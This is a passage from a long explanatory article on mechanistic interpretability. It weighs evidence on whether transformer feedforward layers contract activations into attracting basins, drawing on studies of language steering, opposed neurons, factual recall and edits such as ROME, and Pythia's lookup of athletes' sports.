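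The many starting points that led to one path differed in only two of 4,096 dimensions, so this is weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears. Each replacement kept only the two coordinates of its grid point and set everything else to the average over the data, and the researchers measured the recovery in the same two dimensions. Activations from a thousand other texts also followed a broadly similar path in this plane. A return to the path may mean only that the activation looked typical for its layer again, even if the model had lost what was specific to the prompt.

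### From the English basin to the Chinese one

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for basins with a recognisable meaning. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia text from the average for Chinese text. Adding this difference to an activation from an English text often makes the model continue in Chinese. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations is called steering.

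They then mapped how much layers 16 to 19 stretch the space around English, Chinese and Greek activations, using the directions from English to the other two languages as axes. Each language had its own area of low stretching, and English had the largest. When they moved an activation across the border of the English area, the next token changed from English to Chinese.

If steering works by moving activations between basins, it should fail when the added vector is too short or too long for a given activation. The researchers therefore chose the vector's length separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or from another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

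| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming at the basin helped, especially on web text, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the fixed strength. For tokens in other languages, it narrowed the gap between the best fixed strength and the hindsight result by over a third on web text and about a tenth on Wikipedia. So the speed profile contains useful information about how far to move an activation. It is less clear whether the basins themselves cause the improvement, because the table includes no other method that adjusts the strength for each token.

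The language maps also show that whether two activations share a basin depends on the directions considered. Along the direction from English to Chinese, activations from many different English texts lie in one area, but a circle that directly connects two of those activations may well cross a barrier between them. Two prompts can therefore share a basin for language, or even for an answer, and remain far apart in everything else.

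### What a feedforward layer does to directions

In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (August 2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and State separate an activation's length from its direction and study how each layer changes the direction. In six models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, the loss rose by between 0.07 and 1.72 when they kept only the part of the feedforward output that changes the activation's direction. It rose by between 7.19 and 12.96 when they kept only the part that changes its length, almost as much as when they removed the feedforward output entirely. These layers therefore reduce the loss mainly by changing the direction of activations.

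To find possible basins, the researchers looked for critical directions, which a layer barely turns. They call a critical direction an attractor if all nearby directions turn towards it, a repeller if they all turn away, and a saddle if some turn towards it and others turn away. Of 111 critical directions in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, 91 were saddles, 11 were repellers and 9 were attractors.

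A second count in the same paper gives 116 saddles, 16 repellers and 8 attractors out of 140. Attractors made up 15 of 100 with attention alone and 8 of 140 with the feedforward layer alone. If feedforward layers mainly created attractors, the share should have been higher with the feedforward layer. In two-dimensional slices of the space, switching on the feedforward layer could merge basins, but it could also shift or fragment them.

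However, the high number of saddles is weaker evidence against contraction than it looks. In GPT-2 small, a direction can change in 767 independent ways, and a critical direction counts as a saddle even if the layer contracts 766 of these changes and expands only one. Comparing this result with the basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe would require knowing how many of these changes the layer contracts and how strongly, especially near real activations.

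The method also approximates attention as a fixed matrix and accepts a direction as critical if the turning part is at most 5 percent of the combined vector the layer would write. The researchers didn't refine these candidates to exact solutions, and they warn against treating the labels as proof of stability.

A further result seems to contradict the conjecture more directly. Mudarisov and colleagues measured how widely the directions spread before and after each layer. Attention often reduced the spread, and the feedforward layer often increased it again. They define the spread as

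$$D = 1 - \lVert \text{average direction} \rVert^2$$

which is 0 if all directions are equal. But $D$ can grow while some directions merge. Take four directions in a plane at −40, −20, 20 and 40 degrees, for which $D$ is 0.27. If a layer moves the first two to −50 degrees and the last two to 50, $D$ rises to 0.59, although two pairs have become identical. A feedforward layer could therefore increase the spread overall and still bring related activations together.

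### Why "attractor" is a loose term

In mathematics, an attractor belongs to a rule that acts on its own output over and over. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, work out the condition for a block that repeats in this way. Near a state that the block doesn't change, each repetition multiplies a small disturbance along an eigenvector of the Jacobian $J$ by $1 + \mu$, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. All such disturbances die out if

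$$|1 + \mu| < 1$$

for every eigenvalue. For real eigenvalues, this means that each $\mu$ lies between −2 and 0.

A transformer applies each of its layers only once, and all of them have different weights. Knowing what a layer would do if it repeated forever then tells us little about a single pass. Suppose that two layers multiply a small disturbance by these matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

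All eigenvalues of both matrices are 0.5, so applying either layer repeatedly would eventually shrink every disturbance toward zero. But one pass through $B$ and then $A$ makes some disturbances about 4.5 times as large.

The studies also use "attracting basin" for different things. Finlayson and colleagues mean a region that a few successive layers stretch less than its surroundings. Mudarisov and colleagues examine a single layer as if it acted continuously, and Fernando and Guitchounts observe a return to a typical path in two dimensions. The commenter's basins require activations to actually get closer together as they pass through the model. A network can have any one of these properties without the others.

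The small models of Haggi-Mani and Rish come closer to having attracting basins in the mathematical sense. They have six blocks and learn to fill in hidden symbols in artificial sequences. When symbols hardly depended on those a few steps earlier, the activations in a network without attention collapsed to about two effective dimensions out of 64, and further layers changed them little. Feedforward layers can compress many inputs almost completely when the inputs carry little information about the answer. Adding attention made disturbances in these sequences fade even faster. In sequences with longer-range dependencies, the model with attention preserved some disturbances much longer than others. How strongly a model contracts its activations may therefore depend on what the task requires it to remember, and attention can contribute to the contraction.

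### Neurons that write against what they read

If feedforward layers do contract activations, the mechanism should be visible in their weights. Ignoring normalisation, a neuron with the input weights (or key) $w_{in}$, the output weights (or value) $w_{out}$ and the activation function $s$ changes the stretch along a unit direction $v$ by

$$s'(w_{in} \cdot h)\,(w_{in} \cdot v)\,(w_{out} \cdot v)$$

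Where $s'$ is positive, this term is negative if the neuron reads and writes $v$ with opposite signs. The neuron's output then opposes small changes along $v$.

Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how many neurons write against the direction they respond to. For each neuron, they computed the direction it responds to, averaged over real text and including the effect of normalisation, and took the dot product with the direction it writes. They call the neuron opposed if the result is negative. In three training runs of a model with 405 million parameters, 83.2 percent of neurons were opposed after training, compared with half at the start. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, 98.5 percent were opposed after training. Strongly coupled neurons were also mostly opposed in released models such as OLMo-1B, although those in OLMo-1B's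 last layer amplify what they read.

According to Oh and colleagues, earlier work on GPT-2 and Pythia also found that most of the frequently active neurons write nearly the opposite of what they read, but did not explain why. They also mention *Weakening neurons*, a 2026 paper by Gerstner and colleagues, which uses the angle between input and output weights to divide the neurons of gated models into strengthening and weakening ones. Its full title attributes an "outsize influence" to the weakening neurons.

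The opposition developed within the first few percent of training, before the pairs became strong, and didn't form when Oh and colleagues shuffled the order of the tokens. When they reassigned the output weights to different neurons partway through training, the output weights gradually changed to fit their new neurons' input weights, which hardly changed. Reversing the output of the opposed neurons shifted the model's predictions towards common tokens.

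The whole layer also opposes changes along most directions. The researchers split its Jacobian into a symmetric part, which determines how much the layer reinforces or opposes a change along its own direction, and a remainder, which produces output perpendicular to the change. From the fifth to the twenty-first layer of the larger model, over 90 percent of the symmetric part's energy (the sum of its squared eigenvalues) came from negative eigenvalues. Pairs of neurons that read each other's output accounted for more of the Jacobian's symmetry than single neurons that oppose their own input.

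This is the most direct evidence so far that the weights of feedforward layers favour contraction. Still, an opposed neuron doesn't always make a difference smaller, because it may write something else at the same time. Consider three neurons that each read the first entry of a two-dimensional activation at full strength, and a difference of (1, 0) between two prompts:

| Output weights | Difference afterwards | Length of the difference |
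|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| (−0.1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.03 |

All three neurons are opposed, but only the first brings the prompts closer together. The second erases the difference from the first entry and writes it into the second, where a later layer can still read it. The third removes a little and adds more elsewhere. For a whole layer with the Jacobian $J$, a small change along $v$ gets shorter only if

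$$\lVert Jv \rVert^2 < -2\,v \cdot Jv$$

So the push against the change has to be strong enough to outweigh everything that the layer writes.

The second neuron may be closer to what many opposed neurons do. Oh and colleagues found that about seven in ten neurons in the larger model produce output that goes against their own input, draws a response from neurons in the following layers, and barely affects the next-token scores directly. This could be the cleaning the commenter had in mind, but it could equally be ordinary processing, in which a layer replaces information it has used with something later layers need.

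Basins also need some neurons that amplify. In the earlier one-dimensional layer with four neurons, two write against the direction they read and two write along it. Without the amplifying pair, the layer couldn't push apart inputs on either side of the border. Oh and colleagues average over real text, so if natural activations mostly lie inside basins, the opposed neurons would dominate their measurements even in a layer that stretches the space between basins. Researchers could test this by repeating the measurement at the barriers Finlayson and colleagues found, to see whether the balance shifts towards amplification there.

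## How attention and feedforward layers share the work of recalling a fact

Neurons whose output opposes the direction they read could be removing noise or clearing away information that is no longer needed. Factual recall is a good case for distinguishing the two, because we know roughly what information the model needs for a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the attribute is Paris. The model has to predict Paris at the position of "is", so information about France has to move there from an earlier position.

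### What happens at the position of the subject

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues followed that information with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on 1,000 factual prompts. In a second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run, then measured how much of the lost probability came back.

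As expected, restoring activations just before the prediction helped. More surprisingly, so did restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where a single activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

The researchers then restored activations while keeping this position's feedforward layers at their noisy values. Activations from the lowest layers lost their effect, but those from higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing the attention layers instead did not cause this loss. So a clean early activation seems to help only after the feedforward layers have processed it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the last position.

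Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They converted the activation at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, and they call this buildup of related tokens subject enrichment. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". When the researchers set the feedforward outputs of ten consecutive early layers to zero at this position in GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent.

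Enrichment gives related subjects something in common, but it can also move their activations farther apart. Suppose the activations for the Colosseum and the Pantheon start as perpendicular vectors of length 1. The feedforward layers then add three attributes to each, also as vectors of length 1, with different attributes perpendicular to each other and to the starting vectors. Both subjects get "Rome", and the other two attributes differ. The cosine between the activations rises from 0 to 0.25, but the distance also rises, from 1.41 to 2.45.

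Later work confirmed the role of early feedforward layers in some model families but not in all. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. Restoring early feedforward layers again had the larger effect in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers did. Yet when the researchers left those attention layers in their noisy state, the effect hardly dropped. They attribute this to the second method not suppressing attention enough, and report that a third test, which sets the outputs of five layers to zero, again points to attention. The exception comes mainly from one model family, and because the results conflict, it is hard to say what that family's early attention layers do.

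### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by changing facts. Their method, ROME, treats the matrix $W_{out}$ of one feedforward layer as a memory. A key $k$ is now the whole list of neuron activations that a subject produces inside the layer, not the input weights of a single neuron. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes the landmark's key $k_*$, searches for a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer, and changes the matrix to

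$$\hat W = W_{out} + \frac{(v_* - W_{out} k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

If another landmark had the same key, this fraction would be 1, and the model would move that landmark to Paris as well. ROME's edits mostly stayed specific to their subject, so different subjects must still produce different keys in the middle layers. (The edits also carried over to rephrased prompts, although they can fail when a prompt names the subject in other words.)

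The edits are much weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

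ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. A feedforward layer can apparently write a new answer into the residual stream whether or not the old answer came from that layer. This doesn't affect the argument about distinct keys, which depends on how far an edit spreads, not on where the original fact was stored.

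### How the attribute reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues traced the remaining steps by blocking attention between chosen positions in several neighbouring layers at once. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect came in earlier layers. In our example, the information that the answer should be a capital would reach "is" before the information about France.

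The researchers then checked which layers write the answer. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3 percent for feedforward layers. When attention extracted an answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads had to pick it out from many other candidates. Converting middle-layer vectors into tokens is only approximate, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, but the blocking experiments don't rely on that step.

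Attention can therefore produce a shared attribute from subjects whose activations remain different. If a head's OV circuit reads only the direction for "Rome", it outputs the same vector for the Colosseum and the Pantheon, however far apart their activations are. The last position starts with the same token in "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Pantheon is in the city of", so its activation is the same for both prompts until attention adds information about the landmark. The many-to-one step happens because attention doesn't copy most of the differences between the landmarks to that position, so no feedforward layer has to remove them.

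### Contributions that add up

Attention also retrieves much that is irrelevant to the question. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) measured how much each part of Pythia-2.8b directly raises or lowers the logits of possible answers. For prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of its attributes, whatever the question. One such head raises "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads attend to the relation and raise many countries, whatever the subject, and mixed heads do both. The feedforward layers at the last position also raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

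An invented example shows how these contributions can produce the right answer together:

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads and feedforward layers that respond to the relation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Probability among these three | 74% | 16% | 10% |

Either row alone would give Italy less than half of the probability and leave it tied with another answer. Adding the two rows puts Italy clearly ahead without removing "Rome" or "Spain".

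The feedforward layers in this account do write much the same output for different inputs, since their direct effect on the logits hardly depends on the subject. However, the inputs share a relation but not an answer. Prompts about the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower, for example, get the same push towards country names, which leaves the distance between their activations unchanged. The account covers only part of what the layers do, because the method misses anything they write for later layers to process. The evidence also comes from a small dataset that the researchers wrote by hand.

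Chughtai and colleagues connect their findings to the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". They suggest that the recall mechanism works in one direction, from a subject to its attributes. The studies of recall so far all start from a named subject, whereas the commenter's Einstein prompts give attributes and the model must supply the name. A model may therefore use a different mechanism to complete them, and the results on capitals may not apply.

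### A feedforward layer that favours one head

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) describe the closest match to the commenter's noise removal in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 small on 225 prompts, which paired each of 15 wordings of the capital question with each of 15 countries. In layer 9 (layers are numbered 0 to 11), one attention head attends to the country and copies its name to the last position. The other 11 heads also write to that position, and the model adds all 12 outputs with equal weight. The researchers suspected that the feedforward layer that follows makes the relevant head's output stand out.

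To test this, they approximated the feedforward output $m$ as a weighted sum of what was already in the residual stream:

$$m \approx b + w_r\, r + \sum_h w_h\, a_h$$

Here $r$ is the activation before layer 9, the $a_h$ are the outputs of its heads, and $b$ is a constant vector. The weights and $b$ are the same for all prompts. Since the model adds $m$ to the residual stream, the layer in effect multiplies the contribution of each head by $1 + w_h$:

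| Part of the activation | Weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Head that copies the country | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Head with the most negative weight | −0.64 | 0.36 |
| Average of the other ten heads | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Activation from before layer 9 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

This is much like what the commenter described. Attention writes a mixture, and the feedforward layer weakens most of it but not the part needed to recall the fact. But the effect is small. The relevant head's contribution grows by only 8 percent, or about 20 percent relative to the average of the ten heads, and only one head loses most of its contribution. The layer also slightly enlarges whatever was there before, so it doesn't contract activations in general.

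We also don't know whether the weakened outputs were noise. The weight would be negative too if the layer were replacing information it had just used. It would help to remove the most suppressed head before the feedforward layer runs and check whether the prediction improves.

The weights are also somewhat uncertain, because a good overall fit doesn't confirm the weight of any one head. When Lv and colleagues replaced the real feedforward outputs with their approximations, the average logit of the right capital barely changed (13.08 against 13.15). But all the prompts ask for a capital, so the constant $b$ could account for much of the output.

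In layer 10, the capital overtakes the country's name for the first time, and the feedforward layer causes the switch. If we consider only the directions that raise the country and the capital in the final prediction, the constant part of the layer's output points almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.95, compared with 0.36 for the full output. One fixed vector can hardly contain the capital of every country, but it could cause the switch if a trace of the right capital is already present and the layer only has to favour capitals over countries. The head in layer 9 may supply that trace, because it maps some countries to their capitals by itself.

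The last layer then lowers the probability of the correct answer. Its attention heads bring in common words such as "and", and its feedforward layer moves the activation towards an average over the vocabulary, weighted by how often each token occurs. Undoing both effects raised the probability of the right capital in GPT-2 small from 5.5 to 25.9 percent. This feedforward layer does push different prompts towards one output, but that output is the vocabulary average rather than their answer. Lv and colleagues think the model learns to reduce its confidence in this way because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They report the same general steps in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B.

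### Questions with several right answers

A prompt that asks for three French cities has many correct answers, and the model must not give the same one twice. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied such prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, asking for cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. They analysed only the cases where all three answers were right. For Llama, that was 122 of 168 countries but only 1,235 of 8,790 actors.

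At every step, the feedforward layers from the middle of the network onwards raised the logits of all three answers, including those already on the list. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, and the feedforward layers strengthened this effect. To see how the feedforward layers used the earlier answers, Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to them. The feedforward layers then suppressed the old answers less, but they also promoted the new ones less. Having "Paris" on the list therefore seems to help the model both recall "Lyon" and avoid repeating "Paris".

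Several cities stay active until the last few layers, when the model selects one. This fits poorly with the idea that each answer has a separate basin. If the activation had settled into a basin for Paris in the middle layers, the later layers should have reduced any remaining signal for Lyon. The activation could still contract towards a state shared by prompts about French cities, or fall into a basin for one city at the end.

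The suppression is a clear example of feedforward layers helping to remove information, but that information is a correct answer the model has already used. Yan and Jia also caution that it is hard to tell whether a layer is recalling an answer from its weights or amplifying one already in the residual stream.

### Neurons shared by all facts of a relation

If feedforward layers treat prompts with the same relation alike, some neurons should matter for every fact with that relation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country, they selected the 3,000 feedforward neurons (about 0.4 percent of those in the smaller model) whose activity best distinguished prompts with that relation from other prompts. They then set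 these neurons to zero and tested the model on facts with the same relation but different subjects.

Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers. Accuracy also generally fell in five other languages, although the researchers had found the neurons using only English prompts. This suggests that the neurons weren't simply responding to the wording of the prompts, which is similar across all prompts for one relation.

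Some facts depended on these neurons far more than others. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80 to 50 percent. Accuracy at naming a person's occupation was still about 20 percent with 50,000 switched off. Facts the models still recalled with 3,000 neurons off tended to be more common in a large public text collection, but the difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model.

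Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about a person's mother improved in 5 of 11 cases. This could mean that feedforward layers produce some of the interference themselves. However, Liu and colleagues tested only 50 facts per relation, so one extra correct answer raises accuracy by two percentage points, and small gains may be due to chance.

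These neurons group two landmarks together when the prompts are about which country each is in, even if the answers differ. Like the feedforward layers in Pythia, they group prompts with the same kind of question.

### Where subjects have to stay apart

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the activations at the end of the names "Colosseum" and "Pantheon", and let the matrices $M_{city}$ and $M_{type}$ stand for the heads that extract a landmark's city and its type of building. To answer both kinds of question, the model needs roughly

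$$M_{city}(s_1 - s_2) = 0, \qquad M_{type}(s_1 - s_2) \neq 0$$

The difference between the landmarks must affect one head but not another. Merging $s_1$ and $s_2$ would make both expressions zero.

In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the relation comes after the subject, so the computation at the subject's position can't depend on it. In "The capital of France is", the position of "France" can attend to "capital", and the model could in principle keep only the information needed to name the capital. But the text may later call for the name of the French president, and later positions would have to read it from the same activation.

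Contraction would do less damage at the last position once attention has extracted the attribute, because the next token depends only on the answer. Lv and colleagues also found that a feedforward layer at this position weakens most of what attention has just written. At the subject's position, a feedforward layer can still write the same attribute for many subjects, as it would have to when looking up athletes' sports, as long as the rest of the activation keeps those subjects distinct.

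## How Pythia maps athletes' names to three sports

If feedforward layers merge different inputs, we would most expect it where hundreds of subjects share a handful of answers, as when a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, does this. Their study is probably the most detailed attempt to reverse-engineer a many-to-one lookup inside a trained language model. They traced the lookup to five feedforward layers but mostly failed to explain how those layers perform it.

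### Reducing the model to five layers

Each prompt gave one worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then an unfinished line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example didn't favour any of the three answers. The team at Google DeepMind started with several thousand athletes from the database Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent.

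The model's accuracy on this set is therefore 100 percent by construction, and some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that picked one of the three sports at random for each of 1,000 athletes would be right about 333 times. The threshold excludes many such cases, because guesses less often reach that level of confidence.

The researchers then simplified the model, working backwards from its output. Only a few attention heads at the last position directly raise the score of the correct sport, and they mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important head is in layer 16 (counting from 0). Its OV circuit, combined with the model's output weights for the three sports, gives a linear probe that scores each sport by a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe. They also deleted the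 text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 upwards with their averages.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Layers 0 to 15, then the probe | 98% |
| The same, with only the name as input and attention averaged from layer 2 | 94% |
| The same, but stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with feedforward layer 1 averaged as well | 81% |
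| Feedforward layers 2 to 6 on summed name tokens, then the probe | 86% |

The last row covers only two-token names, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. For these names, the researchers fixed the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 so that attention adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The two vectors come from different tables, so the model can tell Duncan the first name from Duncan the surname. Feedforward layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons, then process the sum.

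Apart from layer normalisation, only these five layers can still combine the two names non-linearly. This isolates the feedforward layers better than the perturbation experiments did, but it loses some accuracy.

### Why adding the two names isn't enough

A linear readout of the summed tokens would give each athlete a basketball score of the form $s = f(\text{first name}) + g(\text{surname})$. "Michael" would then add the same amount to the scores of Michael Jordan and Michael Smith, although a shared first name is hardly a reason to expect that they play the same sport. Swapping surnames makes the problem clearer:

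$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If the score $f(\text{first name}) + g(\text{surname})$ is above some threshold for both of them, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because swapping the surnames doesn't change the total of the two scores. If the swapped names belonged to two baseball players, no choice of $f$ and $g$ could classify all four people correctly. A single neuron that receives the summed tokens has the same limitation, because its input before the activation function is also a sum of a first-name term and a surname term.

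Name tokens alone sometimes reveal an athlete's sport, for instance when only one famous athlete has a certain surname. The researchers trained a new linear probe on the summed tokens of 80 percent of the athletes and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. The model has to use the combination of names to do much better.

### Hash and lookup

Nanda and colleagues considered a mechanism they call hash and lookup. A hash function turns similar inputs into outputs with no obvious resemblance. On this account, the early feedforward layers add a vector that depends on the whole name and is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for other names, even those that share a token. A neuron in a later layer can then have input weights equal to the sum of the vectors for all basketball players, so it responds to each of them but hardly to anyone else,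 and outputs the direction for basketball.

An invented model with nine entries shows what this does to distances. Four entries stand for the tokens Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan. For each of the four possible names, a neuron computes, for example,

$$R(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

which is 1 only if both tokens are present, and writes the result to an entry reserved for that name. A later neuron adds up the entries for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and writes 3 to the ninth entry, basketball, if either is 1.

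| Stage | Jordan and Duncan, who share a sport: distance | Cosine | Michael Jordan and "Michael Duncan": distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed tokens | 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| After hashing | 2.45 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| After lookup | 2.45 | 0.75 | 3.61 | 0.17 |

Hashing moves the representations in both pairs apart. The lookup then adds the same vector to the two basketball players' representations, which makes them point in similar directions but leaves them 2.45 apart.

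Under a rival explanation, single-step detokenization, many neurons would each read the tokens of an athlete's name directly and output all the facts the model stores about that athlete, with no intermediate code for the name. Each neuron would be shared by several athletes, so the model would need fewer of them. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan might respond to "Michael or Tim" together with "Jordan or Duncan", so it would also respond to "Tim Jordan". But the other neurons for Michael Jordan would be shared with different sets of athletes, so their errors would mostly cancel while their outputs for basketball would add up.

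Both accounts require the names to be separated before they are grouped by sport. In the single-step version, both happen within one layer, where neurons distinguish the names and their output weights group them. Under hash and lookup, the separated names pass through the residual stream before they are grouped, so their activations should move apart before they acquire a common sport direction.

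### Evidence against a single step

If every important neuron reads the tokens and writes the sport directly, the five layers should work independently of each other. The researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by replacing what one feedforward layer passes to another with its average, while preserving the earlier layer's direct effect on later attention heads. Performance dropped markedly, especially when they did this to connections from layer 2. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because layer 2 could be making a fixed change that later layers depend on, such as doubling the surname's vector, and averaging would disturb even a change that simple.

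The single-step account also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact the model can recall about a person. For Michael Jordan, the researchers found nine facts that the model could recall. They replaced each neuron's value with its average, one neuron at a time, and compared the effects on pairs of facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. This counts against the simple version of the account but doesn't settle the matter, because the test covered only one athlete and neurons may compensate for each other.

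Their most elaborate test measured where the model combines the two names. Let $a(M, J)$ be a neuron's activation for "Michael Jordan", and let a bar stand for an average over other first names or surnames. The researchers computed

$$a(M, J) - a(\bar M, J) - a(M, \bar J) + a(\bar M, \bar J)$$

This is 0 if the neuron adds up separate contributions from the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the combination. A neuron could be positive because its own activation function combines the names, or because it reads a combination that an earlier layer has already computed. Only the first kind is consistent with combining the names in a single step. In the median case, neurons of that kind directly supplied about 23 percent of the total effect on the sport probe, so most of the combining seems to involve several layers. The researchers made many subjective choices in this analysis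 and warn against relying on it too heavily.

### Evidence for and against hashing

A probe for sport became more accurate on held-out athletes fairly smoothly through the layers. This is evidence against pure hashing, which would ignore what the names mean. Under pure hashing, the probe should do no better on the hashed activations than on the tokens themselves, then improve suddenly once the lookup begins. Accuracy did rise more between layers 4 and 5, which may point to some separation between hashing and lookup.

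The feedforward layers also wrote longer vectors for known names than for unknown ones, even in layers 1 and 2. A hash that ignores meaning should treat known and unknown names alike, so the researchers reject the strict version of hash and lookup. Its failure doesn't surprise them, because even if training began with pure hashing, further updates would probably make early layers favour the names that occur in the data.

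The best evidence in favour comes from the surname swap. The researchers averaged a layer's outputs for two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and then for the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A linear layer would give identical averages. They divided the distance between the averages by the distance obtained with arbitrary unknown names, so a score of 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than arbitrary names are. Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 when the researchers shuffled their weights. In the residual stream, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

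So training makes these layers combine names less linearly than shuffled weights would. But the lookup would have the same effect. In the nine-entry model, the two averages are 0 apart for the summed tokens, 1 apart after hashing and 3.16 apart after the lookup, because only the real basketball players receive the sport direction. The test also doesn't compare individual names, so it can't show whether Michael Jordan and Michael Smith moved apart before the model grouped athletes by sport, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most for merging.

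### The baseball neuron

Most of the lookup is spread over many neurons, but one neuron in layer 5 responds more to baseball players' names than to other athletes' names, separating the two groups with an AUROC of 0.893. When the researchers replaced this neuron's value with its average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. One neuron can therefore respond similarly to many different names, as a lookup requires.

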